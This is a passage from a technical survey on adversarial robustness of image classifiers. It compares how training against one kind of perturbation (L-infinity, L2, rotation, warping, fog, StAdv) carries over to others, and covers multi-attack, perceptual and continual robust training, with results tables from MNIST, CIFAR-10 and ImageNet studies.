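On MNIST, rounding every pixel to black or white undoes nearly all changes of up to 0.3, because only 6% of the pixels in an average digit lie between 0.2 and 0.8. In 2017, the researchers who introduced ensemble adversarial training added this rounding step to an ordinary network. The network then misclassified at most 11.4% of the examples produced by an iterative version of FGSM, about as few as the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues.

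The team then rotated each digit by 20° before running the same attack. Accuracy fell to 65% on both networks, although rotation alone caused an error rate below 5%. Also flipping five random pixels brought both below 50%. Both networks remained robust to L∞ changes to unmodified digits, but a slightly more inventive attacker could get around that protection.

Tramèr and Boneh found a similar gap on CIFAR-10. They searched for the most damaging combination of a rotation of up to 30° and a shift of up to three pixels. Under this attack, an ordinary network labelled 5.9% of the pictures correctly, and the L∞-trained network did little better, at about 9%. A network trained on rotations and shifts reached about 83% but had no robustness to L∞ attacks.

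### Warping, weather and compression

In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared a wider range of attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They trained networks against L∞, L2 and L1 changes, elastic warping, and changes to an image's compressed JPEG version. They used each attack at several strengths because, at a single strength, one attack can look harder to resist only because its budget is larger.

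Training against strong warping improved accuracy under that attack but lowered it under all the others. Training against L2 changes gave slightly less protection from L∞ attacks than L∞ training did, but more from every other attack.

The same researchers turned this into a benchmark for attacks that a defender has not foreseen, in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). The attacks include artificial fog, snow and a striped texture called Gabor noise, each adjusted to cause as many errors as possible. A network's score on an attack is its total accuracy over six attack strengths, as a percentage of the total that adversarial training against the same attack can achieve. The last column of the table averages the scores for L1, warping, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor attacks.

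| Training (budget in brightness levels) | Accuracy, no attack | L∞ score | Average on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L∞, 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L∞, 16, and L2, 4,800 | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

L∞ training with a budget of 4 levels tripled the score on unseen attacks, so a good deal of the protection extends to them. Raising the budget to 32 levels improved the L∞ score further but removed more than a third of the gain on unseen attacks. Someone who tested only with L∞ attacks would have chosen the larger budget and made the network weaker against the others. L2 training gave the best result of any training on a single attack and improved scores on every unseen attack except fog. Training on both L∞ and L2 took twice as much computation and added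 only 0.2 points.

Some methods help without adversarial examples. AugMix, which mixes several random alterations of each training image, raised a standard network's average score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its accuracy on clean images from 94.2% to 95.1%. L2 training raised the score far more but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points.

### Where protection spreads

In *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) tested CIFAR-10 networks against twelve types of attack. They trained one network on ten-step L∞ attacks at 8/255 and another on ten-step L2 attacks of length 0.5. The table shows accuracy under some of the twelve attacks. StAdv warps the picture slightly by moving pixels small distances, and ReColor shifts the picture's colours.

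| Attack | L∞-trained | L2-trained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| L∞ | 51.0% | 29.4% |
| L2 | 59.4% | 70.0% |
| JPEG | 54.0% | 64.2% |
| ReColor | 56.3% | 33.7% |
| Elastic warping | 51.0% | 45.1% |
| Snow | 36.8% | 24.6% |
| StAdv | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Worst of all twelve | 1.3% | 0.1% |

The L∞-trained network averaged 48.7% accuracy over the twelve attacks, almost as high as under the attack it had trained on. But an attacker who can choose the most effective of the twelve for each picture fools the network on nearly every picture, mostly with StAdv. The comparison doesn't include a network trained without adversarial examples, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy under snow or JPEG changes comes from adversarial training and how much from those attacks being mild.

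*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) gives more encouraging results for networks that start from large pretrained models. It covers 40 pretrained models, fine-tuned on six small image datasets with ten-step L∞ attacks at 4/255. The tests use 23 perturbations. Eleven are common corruptions, such as noise, blur, snow, pixelation and contrast changes, which are not optimised to fool the network. The other twelve combine each of the four attacks in AutoAttack with each of three norms, so they represent only three kinds of change in the sense used here.

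On two datasets, one of everyday objects and one of satellite images, the best networks were more than 80% accurate in every test category: clean images, L∞, L2 and L1 attacks, and common corruptions. Networks that ranked high in one category also tended to rank high in the others. The average rank correlation between categories was 0.795 across all networks, and higher for large networks (0.850) than for small ones (0.611).

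A network can rank first in every category and still fail often, so a high correlation does not imply high accuracy. One of the five categories is clean accuracy, and a better pretrained model could improve all five even if adversarial training contributed nothing. The benchmark includes no networks fine-tuned without adversarial examples, so it cannot separate the effect of pretraining from that of adversarial training. Its best network was a convolutional one, pretrained in the ordinary way on a large labelled dataset and then adversarially fine-tuned with TRADES.

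### Training on several kinds of perturbation

The obvious way to widen protection is to train on more types of attack. Tramèr and Boneh computed one adversarial example of each type for every image, then trained either on all of them or only on the one with the highest loss. Training only on the highest-loss example usually did slightly better against an attacker who picks the worst type for each image.

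The table compares its accuracy against that attacker with the accuracy of separate specialist networks, each trained and tested on one type. The weakest specialist's accuracy is what a single network could reach if it matched every specialist and always failed on the same images. The last column gives the accuracy when the attacker combines two types, for example half the allowed rotation and half the pixel budget.

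| Dataset and attacks | Weakest specialist | One network, worst type | One network, combined types |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L∞, L1 and L2 | 71.8% | 52.4% | – |
| MNIST, L∞ and rotation | 91.4% | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and L1 | 66.2% | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ and rotation | 71.0% | 65.7% | 56.0% |

Training on several types of attack therefore works much better than training on one and expecting the robustness to carry over. On CIFAR-10, the network trained only on L∞ attacks kept 16.4% accuracy against the worse of L∞ and L1, compared with 61.1% after training on both. But a single network trained on several types does not match networks that each specialize in one. On MNIST, the network trained on three norms again learned thresholding filters that masked gradients, which explains part of its large shortfall.

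Combining L∞ and L1 changes helped the attacker only a little. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the combination cannot help at all against a linear classifier, because the damage from a mixture is the weighted average of the damage from each part. This argument does not apply to rotation, which does more than add a small amount to each pixel, and mixing rotation with pixel changes created a clearly stronger attack than either alone.

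The CIFAR-10 networks trained on two types of perturbation classified every attacked training image correctly, so their errors on test images come from poor generalisation. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) also reports lower robust accuracy on test images when both training and testing cover L1, L2 and L∞ attacks, and finds that more training data raises this accuracy.

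If training uses every attack type on every image, computation grows in proportion to the number of types. Picking one type at random each time takes less computation. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes refinements that more often pick attacks the network resists poorly. It also notes that practitioners commonly fine-tune an existing network because training from scratch often fails to balance the types.

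*Generalist++* (2025) reports that a standard adversarially trained ResNet-18 has an accuracy of 44.37% under L∞ attacks, 56.99% under L2 attacks and 50.68% for their "union". The "union" figure is the average of the other two, so it overstates accuracy against an attacker who can choose between the norms, which cannot exceed 44.37%.

### Perceptual distance

Another approach tries to replace the list of attacks with a single limit that matches human vision. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) introduced perceptual adversarial training, which measures the change to an image with LPIPS, a distance between a neural network's internal representations of two images. A slight warp or colour shift can alter many pixels and still be small by this measure. The training attack searches for the most damaging image within a given LPIPS distance, so one limit can cover many kinds of change that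 look small to people.

The paper describes the method as the first known form of adversarial training that generalises to unforeseen kinds of attack without refusing to classify some inputs. LPIPS is a learned approximation of human judgement, so the protection depends on how closely it matches human perception. Dai and colleagues consider defences of this kind efficient because they need no updates when a new attack appears. However, they do not consider them robust enough across attacks to rely on alone.

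### Adding new attacks over time

Dai and colleagues therefore studied a defender who learns about attacks one by one and has to update a network already in use. They trained a CIFAR-10 network against L2 attacks, then introduced StAdv, L∞ and ReColor attacks in turn, fine-tuning the network for ten epochs each time.

Fine-tuning only on the newest attack made the network less robust to the earlier ones. After fine-tuning on StAdv, accuracy under L2 attacks fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. After further fine-tuning on L∞ attacks, accuracy under StAdv fell from 54.5% to 11.2%.

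To reduce forgetting, they added a penalty on how far an attack can move the network's class scores from their values on the clean image. They proved that, for any two attacks, these distances limit how much the network's losses under the two can differ, apart from a term that shrinks as the number of examples grows. So if neither attack can move the scores far, robustness to one must carry over to the other. With the penalty, the same two drops were from 69.8% to 62.2% and from 61.5% to 47.3%.

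The penalty also helped against attacks the network had not yet been trained on. After the initial L2 training, accuracy under StAdv was 48.2% with the penalty and 2.1% without it. The penalty lowered accuracy on clean images by less than two points, but it doubled the time this first stage took.

The table compares ways of defending against all four attacks. For the worst-case figure, the attacker again chooses the most damaging attack for each picture. The fine-tuning hours include the initial training and all three updates.

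| Method | Worst case | Average of the four | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch, worst attack for each image | 37.4% | 54.2% | 61.1 |
| From scratch, one random attack per batch | 30.8% | 54.3% | 13.2 |
| Fine-tuning, worst known attack for each image | 36.0% | 57.7% | 26.8 |
| Fine-tuning, one known attack per batch | 29.4% | 54.4% | 15.7 |
| The same, with the penalty | 34.9% | 58.9% | 26.9 |

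Fine-tuning with the penalty came within 2.5 points of the best worst-case result in less than half the time that result took. But over the whole sequence, it took as long as fine-tuning on the worst known attack without the penalty and was about one point less accurate in the worst case. Its advantage is faster updates. Adding the fourth attack took 3.4 hours with the penalty and 8.5 hours with the worst-attack method. This difference matters to a defender because the network stays exposed until the update is ready. On CIFAR-100 and on a ten-class subset of ImageNet, training from scratch on all four attacks gave better results than fine-tuning with the penalty.
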